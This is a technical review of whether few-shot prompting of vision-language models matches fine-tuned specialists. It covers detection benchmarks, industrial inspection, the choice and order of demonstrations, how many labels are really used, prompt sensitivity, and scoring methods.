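If a square box 100 pixels wide is 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low, its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box is 8,100 / 11,900, or 0.68. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when the model gives correct boxes more confidence than wrong ones and misses few objects. It is averaged over all classes and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced box would count as correct at only the four lowest thresholds.

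Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, assembled 100 detection datasets that include X-rays, thermal images, aerial photos and factory defects. They chose datasets that a model could not solve from the class names alone. In the few-shot track, each system gets ten labelled objects per class. The table gives mAP on a 20-dataset subset that later studies also used.

| System | No example images | Ten examples per class in the prompt | Trained on the ten examples per class |
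|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.5 | 10.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.0 | 23.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 11.4 | 7.0 | 13.2–14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion weights | 11.9 | 9.8 | not tested |
| GroundingDINO (specialist) | 16.8–17.3 | not tested | 33.3–35.7 |

*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) reports the prompting results for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL. Example images lowered the scores of both Qwen models and barely helped Gemini 3 Pro. Training on the same examples roughly doubled the score of GroundingDINO, a detector that takes class names as text. The best entry in a 2025 competition on these 20 datasets scored 50.1.

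On the full set of 100 datasets, Robicheaux and colleagues report scores of 9.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with example images and 33.3 for the trained GroundingDINO. Even YOLOv8n, a very small detector, scored 20.1 after training on the ten examples per class, and YOLO detectors trained on all the data reached 55 to 56. The paper gives two zero-shot scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3 and 5.6. The example images lowered its score only if 13.3 is correct, and the results on the 20-dataset subset support that figure.

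Fine-tuning a vision-language model does not always close the gap with a specialist detector. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the trained GroundingDINO scored two and a half times as high as the best LoRA version of the smaller Qwen3-VL, trained on the same examples. Most of GroundingDINO's lead must therefore come from its design and its earlier training on detection.

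Bounding boxes are probably harder to teach by example than class names because their coordinates apply only to the demonstration image. If a new weld X-ray looks like one labelled "porosity", repeating that label may well be right. To produce boxes, the model has to work out what the object looked like in the demonstration, find everything similar in the new image, and write four numbers for each match. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

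Robicheaux and colleagues suggest other causes. General models don't normally give a confidence score for each box, which mAP requires for ranking, and they often draw overlapping boxes around the same object. They may also have learned to detect objects only from prompts in a fixed format that doesn't include examples. The example images may also contain unlabelled objects, because the benchmark guarantees complete labels for only one class per example.

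Qwen3-VL does about as well as GroundingDINO on popular benchmarks of more common objects, so writing coordinates is not the whole problem. Gare and colleagues got better results by turning the examples into words. Their method starts from a description of each class and runs the model on the labelled images. It then shows the model its worst false alarms and missed objects and has it revise the description, so the final prompt contains only text. With this method and confidence scores for each box, the larger Qwen3-VL's score rose from 11.9 to 19.4, and to 21.6 when the model checked each box in a separate question. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 26, at least seven points below the trained GroundingDINO.

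A small microscopy study, *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025), also found little benefit from examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 score rose from 0.17 with one example to 0.21 with three and then levelled off.

### Factory inspection

In factories, a few dozen labelled images may be enough to train a useful specialist. *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on four tasks, with 18 to 30 images for each. One version learned from the images and labels alone. The other also learned from explanations by GPT-4.1, which was given each training image with its correct label and wrote three explanations of why the label was right. The paper compared these models with GPT-4.1 prompted with one example image per category.

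| Task (categories) | Training images | Test images | GPT-4.1, prompted | Small model, labels only | Small model, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading concrete aggregate (9) | 18 | 108 | 29.6% | 75.2% | 77.8% |
| Steel surface defects (6) | 30 | 360 | 91.1% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| Steel microstructure (5) | 30 | 120 | 71.7% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| Weld X-rays (4) | 24 | 240 | 65.0% | 73.3% | 75.0% |

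The paper's text says the small model won on three of the four tasks, but its results show two wins and two losses. The comparison is also uneven, because the small model learned from two to six images per category while GPT-4.1 was given only one. GPT-4.1 might have done better with more examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are some evidence against that, since its aggregate score rose only from 24.1% with no examples to 27.8% with a few, and its score on welds fell slightly.

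The explanations added 1.7 to 4.4 points. Repeating each labelled image four times gave no improvement on three of the tasks, so the gains don't seem to come from extra training steps. On steel microstructure, though, repetition worked better than the explanations (70.8%). The explanations also had to start from the correct label. When Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the labels itself, it was usually wrong about aggregate, and a small model trained on its output scored only 57.4%.

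Generating the explanations and training the model took under two hours per task on a graphics card that rents for about $1 an hour. For a factory that already has two dozen labelled images, training a specialist model may therefore be cheap enough to try alongside prompting.

### Which tasks have small gaps?

Prompting may work best on familiar kinds of image, but this is an inference from a few comparisons, because no study varies one feature of a task while holding the others fixed. The clearest evidence on unfamiliar images comes from detection, because the output has the same form across fields. In results from Gare and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro with example images scored 26.9 on sports, level with the trained GroundingDINO's 26.3. It scored 26.7 against 34.5 on documents, 31.3 against 45.7 on plants and animals, and 2.6 against 23.3 on medical images. The sports and medical results fit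 this pattern, since sports photos are common on the web and medical scans are much less so.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. GroundingDINO also started at 0.4 on the medical datasets, so it had no initial advantage over the general models. Training on ten examples per class raised its score to between 23 and 35, depending on the run. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, no method of adapting the smaller Qwen3-VL to the same examples raised its score above 1.0. The examples evidently contained useful information that the general model could not learn.

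The gap also seems to widen when categories differ only slightly. With ten random examples of each category, GPT-4V separated tumour from normal tissue in CRC100K with 90% accuracy, but it fell far behind the specialists when it had to choose among all eight tissue types. GPT-4.1 did very well on steel defects such as scratches and patches, which look quite different from one another, but badly on concrete aggregate, where the categories differ in stone size and the mix of sizes. In these cases the number of categories varies along with their similarity, so it is hard to say which matters more.

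How well prompting works also depends on the form of the output. Most of the cases where it beats or nearly matches a specialist are in classification, where the model picks from a short list, while large gaps are common in detection. In SMMILE, the five models that Rabow and colleagues examined most closely got none of the questions with numerical answers right.

Prompting may also work better when people can describe the relevant difference in words, as the 2023 study of few-shot classification suggested. Rewriting the class descriptions and checking each box raised the larger Qwen3-VL's score on documents from 7.8 to 25.2, but its score on medical images stayed below 1.

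## How far do the choice, order and wording of examples move the score?

Several of the best medical results came from prompts with examples chosen separately for each test image. The Flamingo paper had already reported that choosing examples this way added almost ten points to its largest model's accuracy on ImageNet. The order of the examples, the wording around them and even the definition of "zero-shot" also move scores, sometimes enough to decide whether prompting appears to match fine-tuning.

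### Choosing examples that resemble the query

Retrieved demonstrations are examples that a program picks because they resemble the query. Alayrac and colleagues used a simple version:

1. They ran every image in the support set through Flamingo's vision encoder and stored the resulting vectors.
2. They ran the query image through the same encoder.
3. They compared the query's vector with each stored one.
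4. They put the 16 most similar examples in the prompt, from least to most similar, so that the nearest came directly before the query.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If $f(q)$ is the vector for the query image and $f(x_i)$ the vector for a stored image, then

$$\text{sim}(q, x_i) = \frac{f(q)\cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(q)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert}$$

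Choosing examples that resemble the test image helps on ImageNet because they are more likely to show the right category. Sixteen random examples cover at most 16 of the 1,000 categories, so they include the right one less than 2% of the time, while the nearest neighbours of a beagle photo probably include other beagles.

The size of the pool mattered more than the length of the prompt:

| Examples in the prompt | How Flamingo's developers chose them | Labelled images to search | ImageNet accuracy |
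|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | At random | none | 66.4% |
| 8 | Most similar | 1,000 | 71.9% |
| 16 | Most similar | 1,000 | 71.7% |
| 16 | Most similar | 5,000 | 76.0% |
| 16 | Most similar, averaged over six orders | 5,000 | 77.3% |

Enlarging the pool of labelled images from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the score by 4.3 points, while retrieving 16 examples instead of 8 did not raise it. The larger pool still counts as "five-shot" by the conventions of image classification because it holds five images per category. But someone has to label all 5,000 images, and a researcher could train on them instead. The fair comparison is therefore with the same model fine-tuned on those images, which Alayrac and colleagues did not test.

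Retrieval usually raises scores by less than this. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about unusual situations, reports that retrieved examples beat random ones in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task, by about four points on its visual task and two on its language task. Retrieval can also lower scores, as it did for Idefics2 on two benchmarks in the MimIC experiments.

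Which kind of similarity works best depends on the task. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, compared examples with similar images to examples with similar text. In one test, none of the questions could be answered from the photo, and the model was supposed to say so. In another, the model had to count how often a letter occurs in a printed word. Each prompt had eight examples, and each test had 500 items.

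| Task and model | Zero-shot | Random examples | Similar images | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, OpenFlamingo-9B | 17.4% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 75.0% |
| Unanswerable questions, IDEFICS-80B | 2.0% | 59.6% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Unanswerable questions, GPT-4o | 28.2% | 33.4% | 40.0% | 46.6% |
| Counting letters, OpenFlamingo-9B | 9.4% | 60.4% | 57.4% | 38.2% |
| Counting letters, IDEFICS-80B | 36.4% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
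| Counting letters, GPT-4o | 77.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 85.8% |

Selecting examples by text similarity worked best on the unanswerable questions and worst on counting, where the information is in the image. The result on unanswerable questions needs some caution, because a model that declined every question would score 100% on them, and text similarity may have filled the prompt with other unanswerable questions.

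The choice of examples also affected whether models followed the labels in them. Xu and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in the examples for a task about what a photo contains. Every model kept giving the true answers when the examples were random or chosen for similar images. When the examples were chosen for similar text, all the open models tended to give the swapped answers, but GPT-4o did not.

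Some newer methods train the retriever. *GRIP* (2026) describes several, mostly for text models, that learn from a model's feedback which examples help it. But in *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), plain nearest-neighbour retrieval consistently beat a trained selector on AVA, a task with subjective answers.

### The order of the examples

Flamingo's developers put the nearest example last because language models tend to give extra weight to the end of a prompt, a tendency called recency bias. Rabow and colleagues measured this bias on 69 medical problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the query. Putting such an example last rather than earlier raised a model's score by up to 71 points, and putting one first rather than later lowered it by up to 47 points.

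A model that only repeated the last answer would get every problem right in the first arrangement and none when the last answer was different. The worst-affected model must have come fairly close to doing that. These are the largest swings among nine open models on a small set of problems, so a typical effect is smaller. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues found that reordering the examples changed text models' accuracy by about 15% in either direction.

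A researcher can reduce the effect by averaging over several orders, which is a form of prompt ensembling. For each possible answer $y$, Alayrac and colleagues averaged the log-probability over six random orders $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_6$ of the retrieved examples $S$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} \log p(y \mid q, \pi_j(S))$$

They then picked the answer with the highest score. This added 1.3 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on Kinetics700, the set of action videos. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers and six times as many model runs.

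The order within each item matters too. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) found that putting the image before the question consistently worked better than putting the question first, across three models and three benchmarks.

### Does the model use the images in the examples?

Each demonstration contains an image and some text, and a model might use only one of them. Xu and colleagues tested this with four demonstrations per prompt. They removed the images, blanked them out, added noise to them or swapped them between demonstrations. Separately, they removed or swapped the questions and answers.

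On photos in unusual styles and on most of the medical questions, IDEFICS-80B did about as well with the wrong images in its examples as with the right ones. Changing the text usually lowered accuracy, on some tasks to below the zero-shot level. Removing or replacing the images did lower accuracy on one task, which asks for a particular entry in a document, such as the value next to a printed label, though noise made little difference. The evidence for this exception is weak, because IDEFICS-80B could hardly do the task, and Idefics2, which Xu and colleagues used instead, got only 30 of 200 items right even with intact examples.

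Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (October 2025) ran a similar test on captioning in *What do vision-language models see in the context?* They gave seven models with 4 to 9 billion weights retrieved examples from COCO and scored the models' captions with CIDEr-D. When they blacked out the images in the examples and kept the captions, most models did about as well as before. They conclude that these models learn from the text of the examples and hardly use the images.

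The retrieval method weakens that conclusion. dos Santos and colleagues chose examples that looked similar to the query image, so the captions alone contained a lot of information about it. A model could do well by drawing on those captions, whether or not it could see the example images. Blacking out the images of randomly chosen examples would be a cleaner test.

Idefics2 and OpenFlamingo, which were trained on documents that mix images and text, improved as the number of examples grew. Models trained on single images with captions mostly got worse, and LLaVA-1.5's score fell to zero with eight or more examples. Papers that each test only one of these groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether examples help.

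Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable responses, made Idefics2 much better at captioning with no examples. With examples, however, the tuned version levelled off about 20 CIDEr-D points below the untuned one. After the first layer, it also paid little attention to the middle of the prompt, where most of the examples were. This suggests that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on examples. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the tuned version's CIDEr-D score would also fall if it had merely learned to word captions differently.

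An example from the wrong task can also lower scores. When Rabow and colleagues added one irrelevant example to each medical prompt, the average score of nine models fell from 24.9% to 22.7%. When the irrelevant example came from the same medical specialty, the average was 22.6%. Both drops are just over two points, or about 9% in relative terms, and one of the nine models improved in both cases.

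### What counts as zero-shot?

The gain from demonstrations depends on the zero-shot score as much as on the few-shot score. Alayrac and colleagues argued that the two text-only examples in Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompt take no more effort than writing a good description of the task, and that tuning such a description would use labelled examples anyway. A single text example hurt performance badly because the model imitated it too closely, and using more than two helped only slightly. The model needed no text examples when it only had to choose from a fixed list of answers, which suggests that the examples mainly showed it what form the answer should take.

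Flamingo's reported gains therefore leave out most of what a model learns about the form of the answer. On VQAv2, the largest model's score rose from 56.3 to 67.6 with 32 demonstrations, a gain of 11.3 points. If it had scored 40 with no examples of any kind (an invented figure), the same result would count as a gain of 27.6 points.

Published gains differ by about this much. On VQAv2, Flamingo-9B gained 8.6 points from 32 demonstrations, while the IDEFICS model of the same size gained 26.9 in the MimIC experiments. Their few-shot scores were only about four points apart, but their zero-shot scores differed by more than 22. Different zero-shot prompts could explain much of the zero-shot gap, although the models' training also differed.

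The baseline does not affect whether prompting beats fine-tuning, but it changes how much of the gain is attributed to the examples. In their study of training priors, Wang and colleagues used the same instructions at every number of demonstrations, including zero, so a change in the instructions cannot explain their gains.

### Labels that the shot count leaves out

A researcher who tries ten prompts on 200 labelled questions and keeps the best has used 200 labels, even if the final prompt contains only 16 examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, a researcher has to make every choice with the few examples alone. They argue that a tuned result belongs next to a model trained on the same total number of labels:

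$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{examples}} + N_{\text{validation}}$$

In this case the comparator would be a model fine-tuned on 216 examples, not 16.

To see how much the extra labels matter, Perez and colleagues tested nine text models on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with five examples and about 12 prompt wordings for each kind. They chose among the wordings by cross-validation, which needs no labels beyond those five. They hid each example in turn and measured the probability the model assigned to its correct answer given the other four.

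The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which Perez and colleagues identified with extra labels. For most model sizes, the chosen wordings beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording in 21% of cases, compared with 9% by chance. The models tested were text models from 2021 or earlier, so the gap may be different for current vision-language models.

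Flamingo's developers cited this work and tried to avoid the problem by choosing their prompts and settings on the five development benchmarks and keeping them nearly the same for all the others. The main exception was HatefulMemes, which got its own prompt, including a transcript of the text in each meme. Perez and colleagues would not call this true few-shot learning even on the other benchmarks, because the settings were chosen using labelled data from other tasks.

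The shot count understates how many labels contributed to results on the development benchmarks. Flamingo used 32 shots on OKVQA, one of its six wins, but during development its developers had about 2,000 labelled OKVQA examples to draw demonstrations from and about 1,000 more to test on. They used these examples to make general design choices, which probably helps less than tuning a prompt for OKVQA alone.

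The label count for fine-tuning should include validation data too. Alayrac and colleagues also used validation data to find the best training settings for each task. These extra labels hardly change the total when there are hundreds of thousands of training examples, but even a small validation set can be many times larger than a training set of 16. Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning text models on a few examples. Its performance dropped by 2 to 10% across eight tasks when they chose its settings without extra labels. A comparison is therefore unfair if only one method gets a validation set.

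### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

The broadest measurement is *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), which tested 61 zero-shot prompts on ten models from 2024 and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Changing the prompt could shift accuracy by up to 15%. Some of the prompts were deliberately unhelpful, including one that told the model to act as a careless student and another with garbled punctuation, so a researcher using sensible prompts would see less variation.

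Ordinary choices of prompt can still reverse a ranking. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest prompt. Averaged over many prompts, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, 57.8% to 57.0%. Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend this kind of average, after dropping the highest and lowest 10% of scores. With 61 prompts, that leaves 49 scores to average.

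The scores of the strongest 2026 models seem to vary less, at least under mild prompt changes. *EPIC-Bench* (2026) compares a plain prompt with two that ask for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored between 53.7 and 54.1 with all three, and the scores of most of the other ten models also varied by about a point or less. The clearest exception was Pelican1.0-VL-72B, which dropped from 35.8 to 24.4 when the prompt included "think step by step".

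*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares the effect of prompt wording with chance variation. Changing the prompt altered GPT-5.5's answers on about 8 to 18% of video clips, but running the same prompt again altered 10 to 11% of them. Asking for only the answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on one task, close to the smallest difference that a test with 120 clips can detect.

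Asking for a particular form of answer can still have a large effect. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) added "Answer with a short phrase" to questions about photos taken by blind people. Four models had declined to answer 27 to 71% of the questions about low-quality photos, and the added sentence cut this to 11 to 43%. Demonstrations with short answers might have the same effect, so researchers should compare few-shot prompts with zero-shot prompts that state the required form. Otherwise, some of the measured advantage of few-shot prompting may be a gain that one added sentence could also produce.

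None of these studies varied the wording around a set of demonstrations. Ismithdeen and colleagues left demonstrations out because they might hide the effect of wording. The captioning study by dos Santos and colleagues offers mixed evidence on whether they do. With few examples, the untuned Idefics2 did better with a simple prompt than with a detailed one, but the difference shrank as the number of examples grew. For OpenFlamingo, the difference remained.

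Fine-tuned models can also depend on wording. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning with a single prompt template lost accuracy on exam questions as the test included more unseen templates. Training with five templates largely prevented this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training text models with more templates. Researchers who test a fine-tuned model only with its training prompt are therefore measuring it under its best conditions.

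### What a fair report of a few-shot score should state

A reader needs enough detail to count the labels and judge how much of the result was luck:

- the number of examples in each prompt, the size of the pool they came from and the method of choosing them
- every other labelled item that the researchers used to choose prompts, settings or a retriever
- the full prompt, including the order of the examples and of the image and text within each one
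- the exact zero-shot prompt, and whether it contained any examples or stated the form of the answer
- the mean and spread over several sets and orders of examples, and preferably over several wordings
- the same information for the fine-tuned model, including its validation data, its training runs and the prompts used to test it

Wang and colleagues report how much scores vary across sets of demonstrations. They note that some of this spread comes from randomness in the model's sampling, because they ran each query only once with each set.

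## Why does the answer change with the benchmark?

Even when a paper reports its full prompt, the meaning of a gain from demonstrations also depends on the task and the scoring rule. Zong and colleagues built VL-ICL Bench after concluding that models can learn little from demonstrations in question answering and captioning, the usual tests of few-shot prompting. Vision-language models can already do both tasks. When they fail, they have usually misread the image or lack the necessary knowledge, and a few examples about other images don't fix either problem.

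### How much of the gain survives a more lenient scorer?

Zong and colleagues suspected that demonstrations on these benchmarks mostly teach a dataset's preferred style of answer. For example, some questions in VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, can't be answered from the photo, and the reference answer is then "unanswerable". A model that replies "I don't know" is right in substance but scores zero under exact match. Once a demonstration contains the word "unanswerable", the model can use that word and get full marks.

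Suppose that 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and that a model recognises 20 of them and answers 35 of the other 70 correctly. If it labels those 20 in its own words, it scores 35% under exact match. If it uses the expected word, it scores 55%, although it understands the photos no better. A judge that accepts any answer with the right meaning would give it 55% both times.

To test their suspicion, Zong and colleagues ran seven models on VizWiz, MathVista (mathematical questions about images) and COCO captions, and scored the output in two ways. The table averages all the models except LLaVA-Next-7B, which failed when the prompt contained several images. Its VizWiz score fell from 54.1 to 0.4 under exact match and from 55.3 to 2.5 under judged match.

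| Benchmark | Scoring | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Change (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Exact match | 14.1% | 21.4% | +7.3 |
| MathVista | Exact match after a language model extracts the answer | 22.5% | 22.3% | −0.3 |
| VizWiz | Exact match | 35.5% | 43.0% | +7.4 |
| VizWiz | Judged match | 39.3% | 42.5% | +3.2 |
| COCO | CIDEr | 101.5 | 115.4 | +13.9 |
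| COCO | Rating by a model, from 1 to 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.3 |

On MathVista, lenient scoring removes the gain from demonstrations because it raises the scores models get without them. IDEFICS-9B is the most extreme case. Under exact match, demonstrations raised its score from 0.5% to 21.0%, but under lenient scoring it already got 22.5% without them.

With lenient scoring, a little under half of the gain on VizWiz remains, and five of the six models still improve by 1.5 to 6.3 points. The paper's conclusion that lenient scoring almost completely removes the benefit is therefore too strong here. But the remaining gain may not come from better vision. Models may learn from the examples that many questions have no answer, and give that response more often. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can learn to respond "I don't know" from examples without relying on the images.

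The COCO ratings are weaker evidence. The judge was told to reward creativity as well as accuracy, and the paper names GPT-3.5 as the judge in one place and LLaVA-Next in another. The drop also comes entirely from one model, InternLM-XComposer2. The ratings of the other five hardly changed, while their CIDEr scores rose by 7 to 27 points.

The models' language components can learn from examples. On TREC, a text task of sorting questions by type, eight demonstrations raised Qwen-VL-Chat from 43.6% to 72.6%. Even LLaVA-Next-7B rose from 49.8% to 71.0%.

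Judged match adds uncertainty because scores depend on which model is the judge. In *CLBench-V*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge the same sets of answers. The average score of one tested model, Qwen3.6-27B, ranged from 24.2% to 31.5% depending on the judge. That seven-point range is as large as the effect of demonstrations on VizWiz under exact match. A few-shot score from one judge is therefore hard to compare with a fine-tuned score from another.

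Scoring by judged match would probably shrink the measured benefit of fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the dataset's wording. But Zong and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show whether the benefit of few-shot prompting or fine-tuning would shrink more.

### Tasks that depend on the demonstrations

As an alternative, VL-ICL Bench contains ten tasks in which the demonstrations supply something missing from the prompt. Four tasks require image output and six require text. Three of the text tasks show the idea best.

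In the task with invented names, the demonstrations might label photos of one kind of object "dax" and photos of another kind "perpo", and the model must then name the object in a new photo. Prior knowledge can't supply the name, because the words have no meaning outside the prompt.

In count induction, each image shows simple objects, and the text gives one attribute, such as "colour: red". The right answer is the number of red objects, but the question includes no instruction to count.

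In operator induction, the image shows two digits with a question mark between them. The question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which from the examples. A prompt might look like this (the contents are invented):

> Work out which operation the question mark stands for, then calculate the result.
>
> (image showing "2 ? 3") Answer: 6
>
> (image showing "4 ? 1") Answer: 4
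>
> (image showing "5 ? 3") Answer:

Since 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 − 3 = −1, the first demonstration alone shows that the operation is multiplication, so the correct answer is 15. Without the demonstrations, 8, 2 and 15 would all be reasonable answers.

The table gives GPT-4V's accuracy. The highest number of demonstrations was five for the two naming tasks and eight for the others.

| Task | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | Highest number |
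|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator induction | 24% | 66% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Count induction | 6% | 30% | 38% | 42% | 32% |
| Invented names | 0% | 14% | 48% | 56% | 78% |
| Same photos, real names | 48% | 56% | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Reading highlighted text | 39% | 32% | 48% | 50% | 49% |

On operator induction, GPT-4V gained 68 points, far more than any average gain on the ordinary benchmarks. A model that read every digit correctly and always added would score about 37%, because addition is the correct operation a third of the time and sometimes gives the right answer even when it isn't. GPT-4V started below that level and ended far above it, so it must have used the examples to choose the operation.

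In the test with invented names, each prompt uses only two names, so a model that picks one of them at random would be right half the time. GPT-4V rose from 0% to 78%, but it could have gained about 50 of those points just by answering with either name. The other 28 points are evidence that it linked the names to the right objects.

With real names, GPT-4V started at 48% and peaked at 90%. It could recognise many of the objects from the start, and the examples probably also showed it which names to choose from. Its gain was therefore 42 points with real names, compared with 78 with invented names on the same photos. But real names aren't always easier. Mantis-Idefics2 peaked at 84.3% with invented names and 49.3% with real ones.

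VL-ICL Bench also includes a task in which the model must copy the words inside a red box. The model could learn this from the examples, but the standard instruction already states the task. With examples, GPT-4V gained only 11 points, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, the best open model overall, gained three. Even within VL-ICL Bench, examples help much less when the instruction fully describes the task. Zong and colleagues note that models could also do count induction without examples if the prompt asked for a count.

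The images cause much of the difficulty. When the researchers wrote the sums out as text, Qwen-VL-Chat rose from 0% to 71.7% on operator induction with eight demonstrations. With images, it rose only from 15% to 25%. LLaVA-Next-7B reached 68.3% with text but fell to 0% with images.

### Three ways to summarise a curve

Since accuracy rises and falls with the number of demonstrations, Zong and colleagues summarise each model's curve with three numbers: its accuracy with no demonstrations, its peak accuracy at any number of demonstrations, and its efficiency. If $a(k)$ is the accuracy in percent with $k$ demonstrations and $K$ is the highest number tested, the efficiency is

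$$E = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K \left[a(k) - a(0)\right]dk$$

Efficiency is the average height of the curve of score against number of demonstrations, measured from its starting point, with straight lines joining the measured scores. On operator induction, GPT-4V scored 42, 60, 68 and 68 points above its starting point with one, two, four and eight demonstrations. The area under those lines is 472, and dividing by eight gives an efficiency of 59.

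Peak accuracy overstates how well few-shot prompting works because it includes the score with no examples, so it can never show that examples did harm. LLaVA-Next-7B read highlighted text correctly 24.7% of the time without examples, 0.8% with one and 0% with eight. Its peak accuracy is 24.7%, the same as if the examples had made no difference, while its efficiency of −23 reflects the drop.

Chance also inflates the peak score, because it is the highest of several noisy scores, as were the "best" scores in the many-shot study. With five independent scores on a test of 60 items, this would add about 7.5 points for a model that gets half right. The real bias is smaller, because the models answer the same questions each time. Users must also choose the number of demonstrations in advance, so they may not get the peak score. For count induction, GPT-4V's peak is 42%, but its score with eight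 demonstrations is 32%. For a fair comparison with fine-tuning, researchers would choose the number using separate labelled items, as they do for training settings.

Efficiency can also be misleading. In one task, models use invented words for yes and no to answer whether two photos show the same kind of object. LongVA-7B scored exactly 50% whenever it was given demonstrations, which a model could do by always giving the same answer. Its efficiency is 45, higher than GPT-4V's 38, because it scored 0% without demonstrations, when it had not seen the permitted words. Yet GPT-4V reached 58%, and only LLaVA-OneVision-72B did better, with 70%.

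### Which kind of task does a user have?

*Mimicking or Reasoning* divides the tasks in this field by whether they make sense without demonstrations. A question about a photo can be answered from the photo and general knowledge alone, while a question that uses an invented name or an unknown operator can't be answered until the examples show what that name or operator means.

This distinction largely determines whether prompting or fine-tuning wins. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on thousands of operator-induction items and tests it without demonstrations. The same image, "5 ? 3", appears with three different correct answers, so even a perfectly trained model could do little better than guess the operation. Prompting wins on this task because the demonstrations show which operation to use. In ordinary question answering, the training answers follow the same conventions as the test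 answers, so a model can learn those conventions by fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

A comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on hidden-rule tasks would be fairer if the rule stayed fixed. A researcher could make the question mark always mean "times", fine-tune a model on examples of that rule, and prompt the original model with some of the same examples. Zong and colleagues did not run this test, so VL-ICL Bench shows that models can learn from examples in a prompt, but not that prompting matches fine-tuning.

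According to *Mimicking or Reasoning*, many very useful tasks are well defined without examples. Someone who wants to read invoices or describe photos can state the request in a sentence. Other tasks fall in between. The nine grades of concrete aggregate in the factory study have names, but an inspector's boundary between two grades may be much easier to show than to describe. The detection datasets in Roboflow100-VL are similar. For these tasks, demonstrations can convey more than a preferred wording.

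Users who know the rule can also state it in the prompt. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *TwinICL*, using rows of simple shapes and hidden rules such as "name the second shape" or "reverse the order". They gave GPT-5.4 the rule, 16 examples or both, on five tasks with 100 questions each.

| What GPT-5.4 was given, with images | Average | Reverse seven shapes | Name the second of five |
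|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples | 59.4% | 96% | 20% |
| The rule | 81.0% | 72% | 90% |
| The rule and 16 examples | 93.2% | 88% | 100% |

On average, one written rule helped more than 16 examples, and using both worked best. But the examples alone did better than the rule on two of the five tasks: reversing the order and merging identical neighbouring shapes into one (82% against 69% for merging). On naming the second shape, the examples alone scored 20%, no better than picking one of the five shapes at random.

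However, GPT-5.4 could infer these rules. Its average rose from 59.4% to 99.0% when Xue and colleagues told it to look for a rule shared by the examples and switched on its extended reasoning, without stating the rule in the prompt. A benchmark that omits such an instruction can therefore make a model look unable to learn a rule that it can learn.

Newer open models still show the gap between text and images that Zong and colleagues found in 2024. Xue and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on 38 rules, presenting each row of shapes either in words or as a picture. With 16 examples, the models scored 12 to 29 points lower on pictures. The gap varied by type of rule. On rules about picking out a shape, Gemma 4-31B scored 95.1% with words and 60.1% with pictures. On rules about comparing neighbouring shapes, the models scored about the same on both, but only because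 they were close to guessing.

### Newer suites

In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on tasks that are well defined without examples. The tasks cover nine skills, including counting, recognising actions and judging where objects are. All the questions are multiple choice, with two to four options.

Four random demonstrations raised the scores of the three models without instruction tuning by 23 to 44 points. Of the 23 instruction-tuned models, 11 improved, 11 got worse and one stayed the same, with an average change of +0.4 points.

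The large gains come mostly from examples showing the model what form its answer should take. The untuned Qwen2-VL-2B scored 18.4% without examples, which is below chance, so it must often have failed to give a recognisable answer. The untuned 7-billion-parameter version rose from 36.2% to 79.1% with four examples, while its instruction-tuned counterpart rose only from 76.0% to 80.2%. Researchers could therefore report that examples more than double accuracy or that they add about four points, depending on which version they tested.

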